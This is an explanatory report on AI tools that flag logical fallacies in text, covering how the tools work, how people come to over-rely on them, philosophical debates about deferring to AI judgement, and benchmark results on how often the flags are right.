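# Does AI fallacy flagging strengthen or weaken people's own reasoning?

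## What fallacy-flagging tools do and how reliance on them is described

Fallacy-flagging tools are programs that mark reasoning errors in a text, such as a news article, a forum thread or a post the user is drafting. They underline a sentence, name the error and briefly explain it. Recent tools run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some are browser extensions that work on any open page. The tools' designers hope to make people more critical readers, but critics suspect that people let the program judge for them.

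### Fallacies, and what a flag means

Fallacy-flagging tools look for flaws in reasoning that leave a conclusion unsupported. This follows how people who study arguments use the word "fallacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from the working definition "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". In everyday speech, the word often just means a false popular belief.

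A formal fallacy is a mistake in the form of an argument. An example is "If it rained, the street is wet; it did not rain; so the street is not wet." This pattern (if P then Q; not P; so not Q), which logicians call denying the antecedent, is unreliable whatever P and Q stand for. In this case, a burst pipe could also have wet the street. An informal fallacy is a mistake in an argument's content, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one usually cannot detect it from logical form. "She says so, therefore it is true" is a decent argument about hearts if she is a cardiologist and a poor one if she is a pop star, though the form is the same. Flagging tools deal mostly with informal fallacies, so they need some grasp of the subject as well as the wording.

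An informal fallacy can look ordinary. In one test item from *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection* (Kutepova and Al-Khatib, 2025), a parent writes, "I guess I should buy my 12-year-old daughter an iPhone," because everyone at her school has one and the parent wants her to fit in with the other children. The item comes from LOGIC, a collection of about 2,300 examples from quiz sites and teaching materials, which labels it *ad populum*, or appeal to popularity. This fallacy offers the fact that many people believe or do something as the reason for believing or doing it. The label could be disputed, since fitting in is a real aim of the parent's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the fallacy with nearly the same argument about a car: everyone else has one and can drive it, so you should too.

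If the label is right, the parent has failed to show that the girl should have an iPhone, but there may still be a good reason for her to have one. She may walk home alone in the dark and need to call someone. Rejecting a conclusion because one argument for it is bad is itself an error, called the "fallacy fallacy". It has the same faulty form as the argument about the rain: if the argument is good, the conclusion is true; the argument is not good; so the conclusion is not true. A flag means only that this argument does not support the conclusion. This is partly why Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, built a browser extension for online forums around fallacies, as they wanted readers to judge for themselves what is true. Given the everyday meaning of "fallacy", though, a reader can easily take a flag to mean that the conclusion is false.

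### From text to flag

Lim and colleagues published the prompt, or written instructions, that they give their language model, a small one from Meta. When the reader clicks a button marked "Find Iffy Content", the extension sends the page's text to a server, which inserts it into the prompt and passes both to the model. The prompt contains an instruction to act as a critical thinker, followed by five fallacies, each with a definition and three examples: appeal to popularity, appeal to authority, appeal to emotion, attack on the person, and questionable cause. If the model finds none of these, it should return the single word "nothing". Otherwise, it should fill in a template for each fallacy it finds, with the exact words copied from the text, the name of the fallacy, an explanation of up to 30 words and a longer one of up to 70. The extension then highlights the passage in the colour assigned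 to that fallacy and shows the explanation when the reader moves the pointer over it.

*Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to news articles. Its extension first filters out sidebars and advertisements. A model then returns sentence numbers and a reason for each suspected fallacy. The page shows coloured underlines, each joined by a curved line to a tag naming the fallacy. Clicking the tag opens a panel with a short explanation, optional layers of correction and evidence, and a chat window.

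The tool can only be expected to find the fallacies on its list. Lim and colleagues dropped hasty generalisation because the model handled it badly, so the tool might well not flag a post that dismisses all dentists after one botched filling. If a sentence is unmarked, the model did not find any of five particular errors in it, but the sentence may still contain faulty reasoning. Some fallacies also depend on facts outside the text. Fan and colleagues include cherry-picking among these, because a reader can't tell that a writer has left out inconvenient data without knowing what the data are.

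The explanation also deserves some suspicion, because in Iffy-Or-Not the same model produces both the label and its explanation in a single reply. A wrong label can therefore come with as fluent an explanation as a correct one, so a persuasive explanation is not independent evidence that the label is correct.

### A label, a question or a conversation

Designers present the model's judgement in three main forms. The most common in the tools just described is a highlight with a label. Such a tool might underline the clause about everyone at school in the parent's message and tag it "appeal to popularity", with a note that other children's phones do not show that this child needs one. Fan and colleagues soften their flags with the words "This may be an example of...", but the reader still gets the suspected fallacy's location, name and explanation all at once, and only has to agree or disagree.

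A tool can also give its feedback as a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) turned the information behind an AI system's classification into a question. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* reproduces an example. The statement is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and the evidence is that Britain ended up repealing a 2010 equality bill. The system's feedback is a question about whether the failure of one bill shows that other government actions must fail too. In the same format, the parent would read, "If everyone at a school has an iPhone, does it follow that a 12-year-old there should have one?" This question identifies the weak step and hints that the answer is no, since people seldom ask "does it follow?" when the conclusion clearly follows. But the reader still has to supply the answer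 and the reason for it.

The third form is a tutoring dialogue. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, a program that argues with a learner who believes the fallacious text. It divides arguments into a claim, the grounds for it, and the warrant, which is the often unspoken assumption that connects the two. In the parent's case, the claim is that the girl should have an iPhone, the grounds are that her schoolmates have them, and the warrant is something like "a child should have what her schoolmates have". At each turn, LFTutor checks what the learner's reply lacks. It explains what is wrong if the learner asks, asks for evidence if it is missing, questions the assumption if the link between evidence and claim is missing, and offers a refutation if the argument is complete but flawed. It also records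 the points in dispute and asks for a new example if the learner repeats an old one.

LFTutor might begin by asking the parent for evidence that girls without iPhones are left out. If the parent mentions a lonely classmate, it might ask why her phone would be the cause. It would argue back only once the parent had put together a full case, perhaps by pointing to other things that the whole class owns and the parent would never buy. Shi and colleagues added this structure because GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model, tutored poorly in their simulated dialogues. In 90% of them, it used only one strategy, advising the student to consider the broader context and balanced perspectives.

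Real tools mix these forms. Iffy-Or-Not offers questions alongside its highlights, and the chatbot in Kutepova and Al-Khatib's study gives a hint only on request and is instructed not to reveal whether an answer is correct. For users, the main difference is how much they still have to judge for themselves.

### Over-reliance and related terms

Over-reliance means following a tool's advice when the advice is wrong. The set of statements that includes the iPhone message also includes a sound one, that online shopping gives people in remote areas access to goods normally found only in large cities. A reader who accepted a tool's flag on that statement would be over-relying. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, treats it as appropriate when people can tell correct advice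 from incorrect and act on the difference. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A reader who has little trust in a tool may still accept its flags to save time.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, produces many such errors. People may act on a wrong alert or miss a problem because no alert pointed to it. Missed problems matter a good deal with highlighting tools, because most of any page is not highlighted.

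Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. It can be harmless, as with a shopping list. Lim and colleagues designed their extension to encourage it. In a preliminary study, they had 12 students read forum comments, study a short primer on argumentation and read the comments again. Many felt more critical the second time but found the reading laborious, so the designers had the extension spot doubtful passages to leave people more energy for checking them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what people offload. Readers who let the tool find suspicious sentences can still judge them, but they have little reasoning left to do if they also adopt its verdicts.

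Epistemic autonomy means governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons. A person can trust a particular doctor or reference book and still be autonomous, if they have good reasons for choosing that source. Deference means adopting another's verdict because they gave it, without assessing the reasons for it. A parent who reads the tag, considers whether the other children's phones are relevant and then drops the plan has acted autonomously. A parent who drops it because the program marked the sentence has deferred. Both end up with the same belief, so one cannot tell autonomy from deference by final answers alone.

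The term "over-reliance" covers only reliance on wrong advice, so it would not apply to a tool that was always right, even though people might lose the ability to do without it. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore distinguish single failures of judgement from overdependence, a settled habit of letting the system do what one could do oneself. Either can occur without the other, and both can lead to deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse. They grant that calculators are worth some loss of speed in mental arithmetic, because they are highly reliable and replace a narrow skill. Critical reasoning, by contrast, is a broad skill on which many others depend, and language models still make mistakes in it. The breadth of the skill will remain a concern even as models improve and make fewer mistakes.

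### Accuracy with the tool and without it

Assisted accuracy is how often people judge items correctly while the tool is available, and unaided accuracy is how often they judge new items correctly without it. The items have to be new because someone who has already seen the iPhone message with its tag may remember the tag. A better test would be a new argument with the same flaw, such as a man saying he wants a hot tub because everyone on his street has one.

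The invented figures below show why the two measures can differ. Each reader judges 100 arguments alone, then 100 with a tool that is right 80% of the time, then 100 new ones alone.

| Reader's habit | Correct alone, before | Correct with the tool | Correct alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out whether each flag is justified | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Copies the flags | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Copies the flags and gives up looking for errors | 60 | 80 | 50 |

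The middle columns are identical, and a trial that stopped there would report three equal successes. A little arithmetic shows how this comes about. Suppose a reader copies the tool on a share *d* of the items, chosen without regard to difficulty, and judges the rest alone. If the tool is right with frequency *t* and the reader with frequency *u*, then

assisted accuracy = *d* × *t* + (1 − *d*) × *u*.

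If the tool's accuracy *t* is 0.8 and the reader's unaided accuracy *u* is 0.6, a reader who copies the tool's answer on half the items scores 0.70. If *u* then falls to 0.5 but the reader copies nine items in ten, assisted accuracy rises to 0.77. A reader who copies every answer scores *t*, whatever the value of *u*.

Even a rise in unaided accuracy needs to be compared with the gains of people who practised without the tool, since people tend to improve at a task by doing it. The first reader's gain of ten points would look less impressive if others had gained fifteen by judging the same arguments on their own.

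Real data also show that accuracy can fail to reflect skill. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) studied AI-assisted decisions in general, not fallacies. It compared the usual one-sided explanation of an AI system's advice with explanations that contrasted the system's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. The contrasting explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more, without reducing accuracy, so a trial that recorded only accuracy would have missed that advantage.

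People who are hopeful about flagging expect it to raise unaided accuracy because flags teach by example. Lim and colleagues suggest that a reader who keeps meeting the same few fallacies, each with an explanation, will learn to recognise them without help. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, adds that reasoning courses have long struggled to get students to apply what they learned to the problem in front of them, whereas a tool that prompts good reasoning on an actual article or decision teaches readers where they need it.

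The worry is that flags replace practice in spotting fallacies. Shi and colleagues argue that automatic detection does not help people recognise fallacies on their own, because they receive the results passively. One participant in Lim and colleagues' study feared that readers would look only at the highlighted parts, assume the rest was accurate and stop thinking for themselves.

So far these are expectations. Lim and colleagues based theirs largely on interviews with 18 users, several of whom said they had grown familiar with the fallacies, but the researchers did not then test those users on new passages without the extension. Shi and colleagues cite no measurement for their claim about detection, which they give as a reason for building a tutor instead.

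## Philosophical arguments about letting a machine judge reasoning

People can think for themselves and still trust others about many things. Philosophers disagree about how far that trust can go before people stop thinking for themselves, so they would also disagree about people who rely on flags. Suppose three parents, Ruth, Omar and Lena, each draft the message about the iPhone, and a tool tags all three drafts "appeal to popularity". Ruth assumes the tool is right and drops the plan. Omar reads the tag, rereads his sentence and asks what the other children's phones have to do with his daughter. He concludes that she is more likely to feel left out without an iPhone, which is a reason to buy it, though a weaker one than he had thought. Lena closes the tag without reading it and sends the message.

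### Self-reliance and dependence

According to an old ideal, people know only what they have worked out for themselves. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that other men's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even if they happen to be true. Ruth fails this standard because she took her new opinion of her argument from the program. Omar does better, though a strict follower of Locke might object that Omar would never have reread the sentence without the tag. Lena has kept her independence but hasn't assessed anything, so she meets the standard only if she had thought the argument through before the tag appeared.

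John Hardwig attacked this ideal in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that if I have good reasons to believe that you have good reasons for a claim, then I have good reasons to believe it too, even if I have seen none of the evidence. Otherwise, he thought, much of what educated people believe would be irrational. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, so each had to take most of the result on trust. He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. On this view, Ruth may be rational to rely on the tool without forming her own opinion about appeals to popularity, provided she has good grounds for thinking that it judges them better than she does. Liking the tool's colours would not give her those grounds.

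Jonathan Matheson and Kirk Lougheed's collection *Epistemic Autonomy* (2022) addresses the puzzle that thinking for oneself seems admirable even though somebody else would do the thinking better on most questions. In one chapter, Heather Battaly treats thinking for oneself and thinking with others as separate dispositions, both of which a good thinker can have. Writing later in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal, Battaly discusses the worry that autonomy without intellectual humility turns into an extreme individualism, whose predicted harms include more belief in conspiracy theories and less trust in scientists. Lena's habit of closing tags without reading them could therefore be a fault even if this tag was wrong.

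### Should the verdict replace one's own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski went further than Hardwig in the book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), arguing that people who reflect on their own beliefs will find themselves committed to believing some things on authority. Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority* sets out the argument in stages, which come to roughly this:

1. I cannot check my senses, memory or reasoning without using them, so the reasonable course is to trust them.
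2. Other people's faculties are much like mine, so to be consistent I must give theirs some trust too.
3. On some questions I judge, after careful thought, that believing a certain source is likelier to give me a belief that will survive my own later reflection than working the matter out myself.
4. That source is then an authority for me, and its verdict should replace my other reasons on the question, not merely join them.

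Philosophers call this replacement "preemption." In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), Zagzebski extends the circularity in the opening step from beliefs to perceptions and emotions, since we can test a conscious state only against other conscious states. But most of the dispute is about the final step. The usual support for it is the track-record argument, which Lange applies to machines in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). The argument is that if a source is more reliable than I am, weighing my own evidence against its output will sometimes lead me to overrule it, and when I do, I'll usually be wrong.

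According to the formula for assisted accuracy, a reader who is less accurate than the tool scores highest by copying all of its answers. If the tool is right 80% of the time and she is right 60% of the time, she gets, on average, one fewer correct answer for every five items she judges alone.

Much depends on the formula's assumption that she chooses which items to copy without regard to difficulty. Suppose the question is whether an argument is flawed, and the tool and the reader make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 arguments, they will disagree about 44, and the tool will be right about 32 of those, so she would do badly by always siding with herself. But suppose she overrules the tool only ten times, where she knows something it had no access to, and is right in seven. She then gets 84 answers right, instead of the 80 she would get by always deferring to the tool. Preemption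 is therefore the best policy only for someone who cannot tell in which disagreements she is likely to be right.

Her own reasons also affect how confident she should be. When her judgment matches the tool's, both are right 48 times in 56, or 86% of the time, but when they differ, the tool is right only 73% of the time. If she had set her own reasons aside, she would be 80% confident in both cases. This gives some support to an objection in Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), that preemption detaches people's beliefs from good grounds they already had. Suppose Omar had noticed the weak step before the tag appeared. It would be odd if he then had to stop believing the step was weak for his own reason and believe it because of the tag instead.

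Baril has two other doubts. Zagzebski defends self-trust partly because distrusting oneself produces inner conflict, and Baril replies that this kind of benefit gives no reason to trust other people. If someone gave you a cupcake for trusting yourself, you would still have no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties were to yours. Baril adds that some people may live better, by their own later reflection, if they work out important matters for themselves, above all in morality and religion. Neither doubt much weakens the case for a fallacy tool. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, and people trust a thermometer because of its record, not because it resembles them. Baril's second doubt might count against using the tool on an argument about abortion, but hardly on one about a phone.

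Ruth's flag concerns only whether her classmate's argument supports buying the phone, so it could replace only her reasons for thinking that it does. Her daughter's walk home in the dark is a separate reason for buying the phone, and even a complete preemptor would keep it. When Ruth dropped the whole plan, she deferred on a question that the tool had not addressed. Zagzebski's reasons for deferring also apply whatever the authority's verdict is, so if Ruth should accept a flag, she should equally accept a verdict of "no fallacy". But an unmarked sentence is not such a verdict when the tool looks for only a handful of errors.

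Ruth also has to know that the tool is better than she is at judging arguments. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension between using evidence to pick out an authority and then believing it on its authority. Ruth could test the tool by judging some arguments herself and seeing how often it agrees with her. If she is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are again independent, she will agree with an 80% accurate tool on 56 arguments in 100 and with a 60% accurate tool on 52. She would have to compare verdicts on more than a thousand arguments to tell the two tools apart with much confidence. Someone weak at judging arguments has the most to gain from an authority but is badly placed to recognise one. Ruth therefore needs outside evidence, such as tests of the tool against answers that experts have agreed on.

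Lange instead proposes treating an AI system's output as one strong reason among others. On this view, users should defer by default unless the question lies outside the area where people have tested the system, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Omar behaves much as Lange recommends. He knows that he wants his daughter to fit in, and he uses that knowledge to decide how far the tag is right. Ruth had the same information but ignored it. Lena may be entitled to withhold trust from a tool with no track record, but only if she has that reason in mind. On Zagzebski's view, however, if Ruth had good evidence that the tool outperformed her, she would be governing herself well by obeying it on the point it covered, and Omar would be taking a needless risk by reopening the question.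 Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) rejects any general rule, whether for always replacing one's reasons or for always adding to them.

Lange expects this approach to protect expertise, because people must stay alert to the situations in which they should not defer. That seems optimistic, because the approach gives them no help in staying alert, and a reader who never looks for exceptions will follow the default every time. The approach also becomes harder to defend on grounds of accuracy as tools improve. If the tool in the example were right 98% of the time, it would be right in 97% of its disagreements with a reader who is right 60% of the time, and she would seldom gain by overruling it. An argument for still doing one's own checking would then have to rest on something other than getting the answer right.

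### Can a language model be an authority?

On the standard definition, an epistemic authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. Many philosophers doubt that language models know or understand anything, because they doubt that the models have beliefs. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), proposed changing the definition. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), the proposal is that deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to base beliefs on. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably connected to the truth.

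Mizrahi objects that language models produce "bullshit", a term philosophers use for talk produced without concern for whether it is true, and that they cannot take responsibility for their outputs. In the title of a reply also published in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". This is a good question, because a thermometer is reliable without any concern for truth. Bell (2026) objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that the new definition is too broad. Tree rings reliably show a tree's age, so they would count as an authority on it. Bell would keep the original definition and reason about AI systems as if they were human witnesses wherever the differences don't affect the question. If two tools disagreed about her message, Ruth would then choose between them as she would between two human experts,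 by asking how often each has been right, whether others agree with it, and what might have biased it.

Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini deny in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. According to a summary by the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow the systems at most weak authority in certain contexts. This matters less for Ruth than it might seem, because whether her new belief is likely to be true depends on how often the flags are right, and she could learn that without deciding whether the program is an expert or an instrument.

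Responsibility is a more serious matter. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. A teacher who wrongly marks a sentence as fallacious can be asked to defend the mark, and may have to withdraw it. It is unclear who would have to do that for a browser extension. Wording such as "This may be an example of..." makes it even less clear, since nobody has quite asserted that the sentence is fallacious. On this view, Ruth has no justification for her new belief until a developer or publisher accepts responsibility for the flag. One could reply that people rightly believe thermometers without knowing who made them, but makers answer for faulty thermometers, and there are agreed ways to show that a thermometer is wrong.

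### Understanding why an argument fails

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that someone who defers to an authority can lack understanding even when the authority is right. She gives the example of Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong and asks a reliable friend instead of thinking it through. If the friend says that it is wrong and is right, Eleanor may come to know this, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why consists of being able to follow an explanation, give it in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case where the details differ.

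Hills was writing about morality, but the account fits arguments well. Ruth can learn from the tag that her argument is weak. She can even learn and repeat the stated reason, that other children having phones doesn't show that this child needs one. But she still might not see what is wrong with the argument of a man who wants a hot tub because everyone on his street has one. To see that, she has to understand when the number of people who own a thing matters to whether to buy it (a phone network that nobody else uses is not worth joining) and when it doesn't. That understanding is an ability, so she can't get it by accepting a sentence. Lena may have had it all along. Omar has begun to develop it, and the hot tub argument would be a fair test of his progress.

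This argument would apply even to a tool that made no mistakes. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes reliably passing on information from understanding, on reflection, why it is true. The argument holds only if understanding is worth the effort in the case at hand. Few people want to understand why their tax software rejected an entry. Judging arguments is different because people have to do it everywhere, often in conversation, where they have no tool to consult.

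A defender of flagging can accept all of this and reply that a flag, unlike most testimony, directs the reader to something she can examine for herself. *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, from the University of Kent, explains the difference with the idea of "epistemic reach". If a friend with insomnia lies about having slept for three hours, nobody else can check afterwards. But if a chatbot produces a remark about stasis and change in Monet's *Haystacks*, a person can look at the painting and see whether the remark fits. She may appreciate something she would otherwise have missed, and she then believes the remark because of what she sees, regardless of what produced it. Omar uses his tag in the same way, since he looks at the sentence and bases his belief on his own view of it. On Hills's account, he can gain understanding from a program that has none, much as a student can learn from a wrong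 answer in the back of a textbook by working out why it is wrong.

But when a fallacy depends on facts outside the text, as cherry-picking does, a reader can't check the flag by looking at the sentence, so it is closer to the friend's report about his sleep. Checking a flag is also less independent than it feels, because a reader who has been told that a sentence contains a fallacy looks for one and may find it in a sound argument. If so, her agreement with the tool is weaker evidence than the 86% calculated above, which assumed that they judged separately.

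The wording of a tool's output may determine whether people examine the flagged sentence at all. Koon wants reasoning tools to be "pre-conclusive", meaning that they contribute to a person's thinking but leave the conclusion to her. His example is a fallacy critique of a news article, which concerns how to think about the article and not what is true. Such a critique does leave open whether the article's conclusion is true, but "this sentence commits a fallacy" is itself a conclusion about the reasoning, which is what the reader needed to practise judging. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) wants AI systems to act as provocateurs that ask where an argument is weak, what it assumes and what the alternatives are. He cites Gavriel Salomon's finding that a computer program which periodically put critical questions to readers lastingly improved their reading comprehension. Sarkar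 also concedes that constant criticism would frustrate users, and that nobody yet knows how many provocations to show or how often. Omar could still use a tool that asks questions the way he does now, but Ruth would find her way harder, because a question gives her less of a verdict to obey.

### Labels and the feeling of clarity

Omar could still stop too soon. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop thinking. This is a reasonable shortcut, since nobody has time to investigate everything. But a system of ideas can produce the feeling without the understanding that normally goes with it, and manipulators can design ideas to do this. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which explain every event by one plot, and the metrics of large institutions, which reduce complicated values to a number.

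A list of five fallacies has some of the same attractions. The names are easy to apply, and they sort a messy discussion into errors that have already been explained. When Omar sees "appeal to popularity", he may feel that he has understood his mistake and not notice that the label only partly fits, because fitting in was one of his real aims. A reader who does this believes he is using the flag as a pointer, but he has accepted the name without looking further. On Nguyen's account, he is in some ways worse off than Ruth, who at least knows she is taking the tool's verdict on trust.

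Experiments support one part of this worry. *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2017), by Carly Giffin, Daniel Wilkenfeld and Tania Lombrozo, begins with Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. In the experiments, people read explanations of somebody's behaviour that appealed to a tendency or condition. They found explanations that named the condition more satisfying than otherwise identical ones that didn't. A further experiment suggested that this was because a name led people to infer that some underlying cause united the cases and was responsible for the behaviour.

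These results do not transfer easily to fallacy labels. Nguyen's argument depends on people ending their inquiry once they are satisfied, but the experiments measured only how satisfying they found an explanation. The experiments also dealt with people's behaviour, where a name might well indicate a hidden cause. "Appeal to popularity" indicates no hidden cause, but unlike "dormitive virtue" it has some content, because it connects the parent's message to the man with the hot tub. A reader who knows the pattern can use its name to recall what usually goes wrong and what to check, but the same label could give a false sense of insight to a reader who doesn't. Testing whether labels end inquiry would require showing readers the same flags with and without the names, then measuring how long they kept examining the passage and whether they noticed which flags were wrong.

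### Flags that nobody asked for

So far the parents have chosen to use the tool. Suppose instead that the school's messaging app starts tagging every parent's drafts without asking. Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with people's inquiries, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. A standard example is a judge who keeps a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury because jurors would give them too much weight. The school's app would be paternalistic in this sense if adding a tag counts as interfering, unlike an extension that runs only when the reader clicks a button. The interference is mild at most, since parents can still read and send whatever they like.

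Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended some paternalism of this kind in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). People are biased, and because they are also overconfident, they tend not to seek the help they need. A voluntary tool would mostly attract people like Omar, who are already willing to reconsider, while Lena would never install it. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts such interference only on two conditions. The reasons for it that concern true belief must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones, and there must be good evidence that it will very probably leave everyone affected better off in what they believe. A tool that helped most parents but led a few to abandon sound arguments would fail the second condition.

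Whether it passes also depends on what "better off" means. Ahlstrom-Vij measures it by true belief, so Ruth is better off if the flag is right about her argument. On Hills's view, she still lacks what matters, and a school that wanted its parents to reason well might agree. Parents who judged arguments accurately with the tags on would be better off by Ahlstrom-Vij's measure, but they could be no better at judging arguments elsewhere.

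*Nudging and Boosting* (2017), by Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff, draws a distinction that closely fits fallacy flagging. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose so that they choose better, without removing options or teaching them anything. The usual example is enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. A boost builds a competence that people can use for their own purposes, such as the ability to read medical statistics. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling the two apart by removing the intervention. After a successful nudge, behaviour goes back to what it was, whereas the improvement from a successful boost should last. They also point out that a boost needs the person's cooperation, because nobody can acquire a skill without taking part. A school can therefore make sure Lena sees a tag, but she will learn from it only if she cooperates.

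Neil Levy has argued that nudges usually work by giving people reasons, though critics often say they bypass reasoning. For example, employees stay in the default pension partly because they take the default as a recommendation, which is often sensible. Levy's *Response to Commentators*, a reply to critics of his book *Bad Beliefs*, defends the broader view that even people with bad beliefs have largely responded rationally to what was available to them. If he is right, a highlight is evidence that a sentence deserves a second look, and Ruth was not irrational to give it weight. But this defence works only if the evidence is good, and Ruth didn't choose its source.

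That point matters more when the same program tags everyone's messages. Parents who misjudge arguments in different ways can correct one another, but if all 200 follow one model, they will all make its mistakes and nobody will object. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* warns that a centralised use of AI against misinformation risks overconfidence in fallible authorities. It recommends an approach in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, in which AI supports public argument between people instead of settling it for them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, likewise hold that language models need to suit the standards of communities as well as individuals, because the models now shape shared knowledge. This would favour tags in the school's app that parents can dispute in front of one another. Lena, who thinks for herself but doesn't read the tags,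 would contribute little to such a dispute, and so would Ruth. Omar could say why he thinks the tag on his message is only partly right, and another parent could reply that he is making excuses for buying the phone.

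## Benchmark tests: how often the flags are right

Before relying on a tool's flags, Ruth would want to know how often they are right. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, collections of passages that people have labelled. They run a detector on the passages and compare its answers with the labels. Some benchmarks test detection, which is deciding whether a passage contains a fallacy. Others test classification, which is naming the fallacy in a passage that contains one. The tag on the iPhone message could be wrong at either step.

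### Scores and data sets

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the fallacies that it catches. A detector could catch every fallacy by flagging every sentence, so researchers usually combine the two measures into one score, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If a fifth of the sentences on a page are fallacious and a detector flags every sentence, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. The false-positive rate, which is the share of sound passages that a detector wrongly flags, also matters to readers.

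The data sets differ in whether they can reveal wrong flags. LOGIC, the source of the iPhone message, sorts its examples into 13 classes, according to Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) in *Beyond Logical Forms*. Every example is a fallacy, so LOGIC can test whether a program names the right type of fallacy, but a program that called every argument fallacious would make no detection errors on it.

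*CoCoLoFa* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) is a larger dataset that includes sound arguments. Paid crowd workers, 143 in all, wrote its 7,706 comments on 648 news articles, with suggestions from GPT-4. Each writer was told either to commit one of eight fallacies or to commit none, and 3,130 of the comments have no fallacy. The labels mostly reflect these instructions, which writers sometimes failed to carry out. Two experts checked 237 comments and found 12 that looked like fallacies but were not.

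For MAFALDA, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) took 200 texts from earlier collections and relabelled them from scratch, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. They found no fallacy in 63 of them. Where they could defend more than one label, they accepted any of them as correct. For example, one writer expects a candidate to win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. This could be a false cause, if the two results are unrelated, or an oversimplified one, if the earlier win helps but other things matter too.

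### Recent scores

In 2023, the best model that Helwe and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5, had an F1 of 0.63 for detecting fallacies and 0.14 for locating and naming the exact fallacy. Later models do better. When Papadopulos and colleagues gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the LOGIC examples and only a list of the 13 classes, the models chose the right class 56% to 63% of the time. Adding typical patterns, such as "because many people do X, X must be good", and similar examples with explanations raised the best score to 74%.

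Some of the remaining errors are reasonable answers. In one LOGIC example, a doctor plans to keep prescribing a drug for pancreatitis because it has been standard practice in the department for years, with satisfactory results. The official label is "irrelevant authority", but the model's first choice was an appeal to popularity. When the researchers let the model list five patterns instead of one, the list included the official label 88.5% of the time.

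Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes a competition to detect fallacies in real comments. The organisers used arguments from Reddit, including sound ones chosen because they resembled particular fallacies, such as a legitimate appeal to an expert. The best entry using the original arguments had an F1 of 0.81, and the runner-up scored 0.75. The best entry caught 78% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments.

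Teams could also enter a separate ranking that used texts the organisers had rewritten knowing each text's label. In the organisers' example, a commenter calls Honda overrated because a friend's Civic died at 80,000 miles and the commenter's own car needed two transmissions. The rewritten version adds that every Honda ever made is just as bad. The best score on the rewritten texts was 0.96, and even a simple program that only weighs which words occur reached 0.88. Fallacies are evidently much easier to detect when the writer spells them out, which commenters seldom do.

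### Sound arguments that look like fallacies

Detectors often flag sound arguments because of their wording. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trained a detector on CoCoLoFa and then tested it on 300 other arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of them sound. The detector had an F1 of 0.86 on CoCoLoFa's own test comments but wrongly flagged 64% of the sound arguments in the new set. About 60% of those contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", which also appear in fallacies. In one wrongly flagged argument, the writer reasoned that they should go to the gym more often because many studies show exercise is good for the heart. A reader who trusted that flag might learn that citing studies is a mistake.

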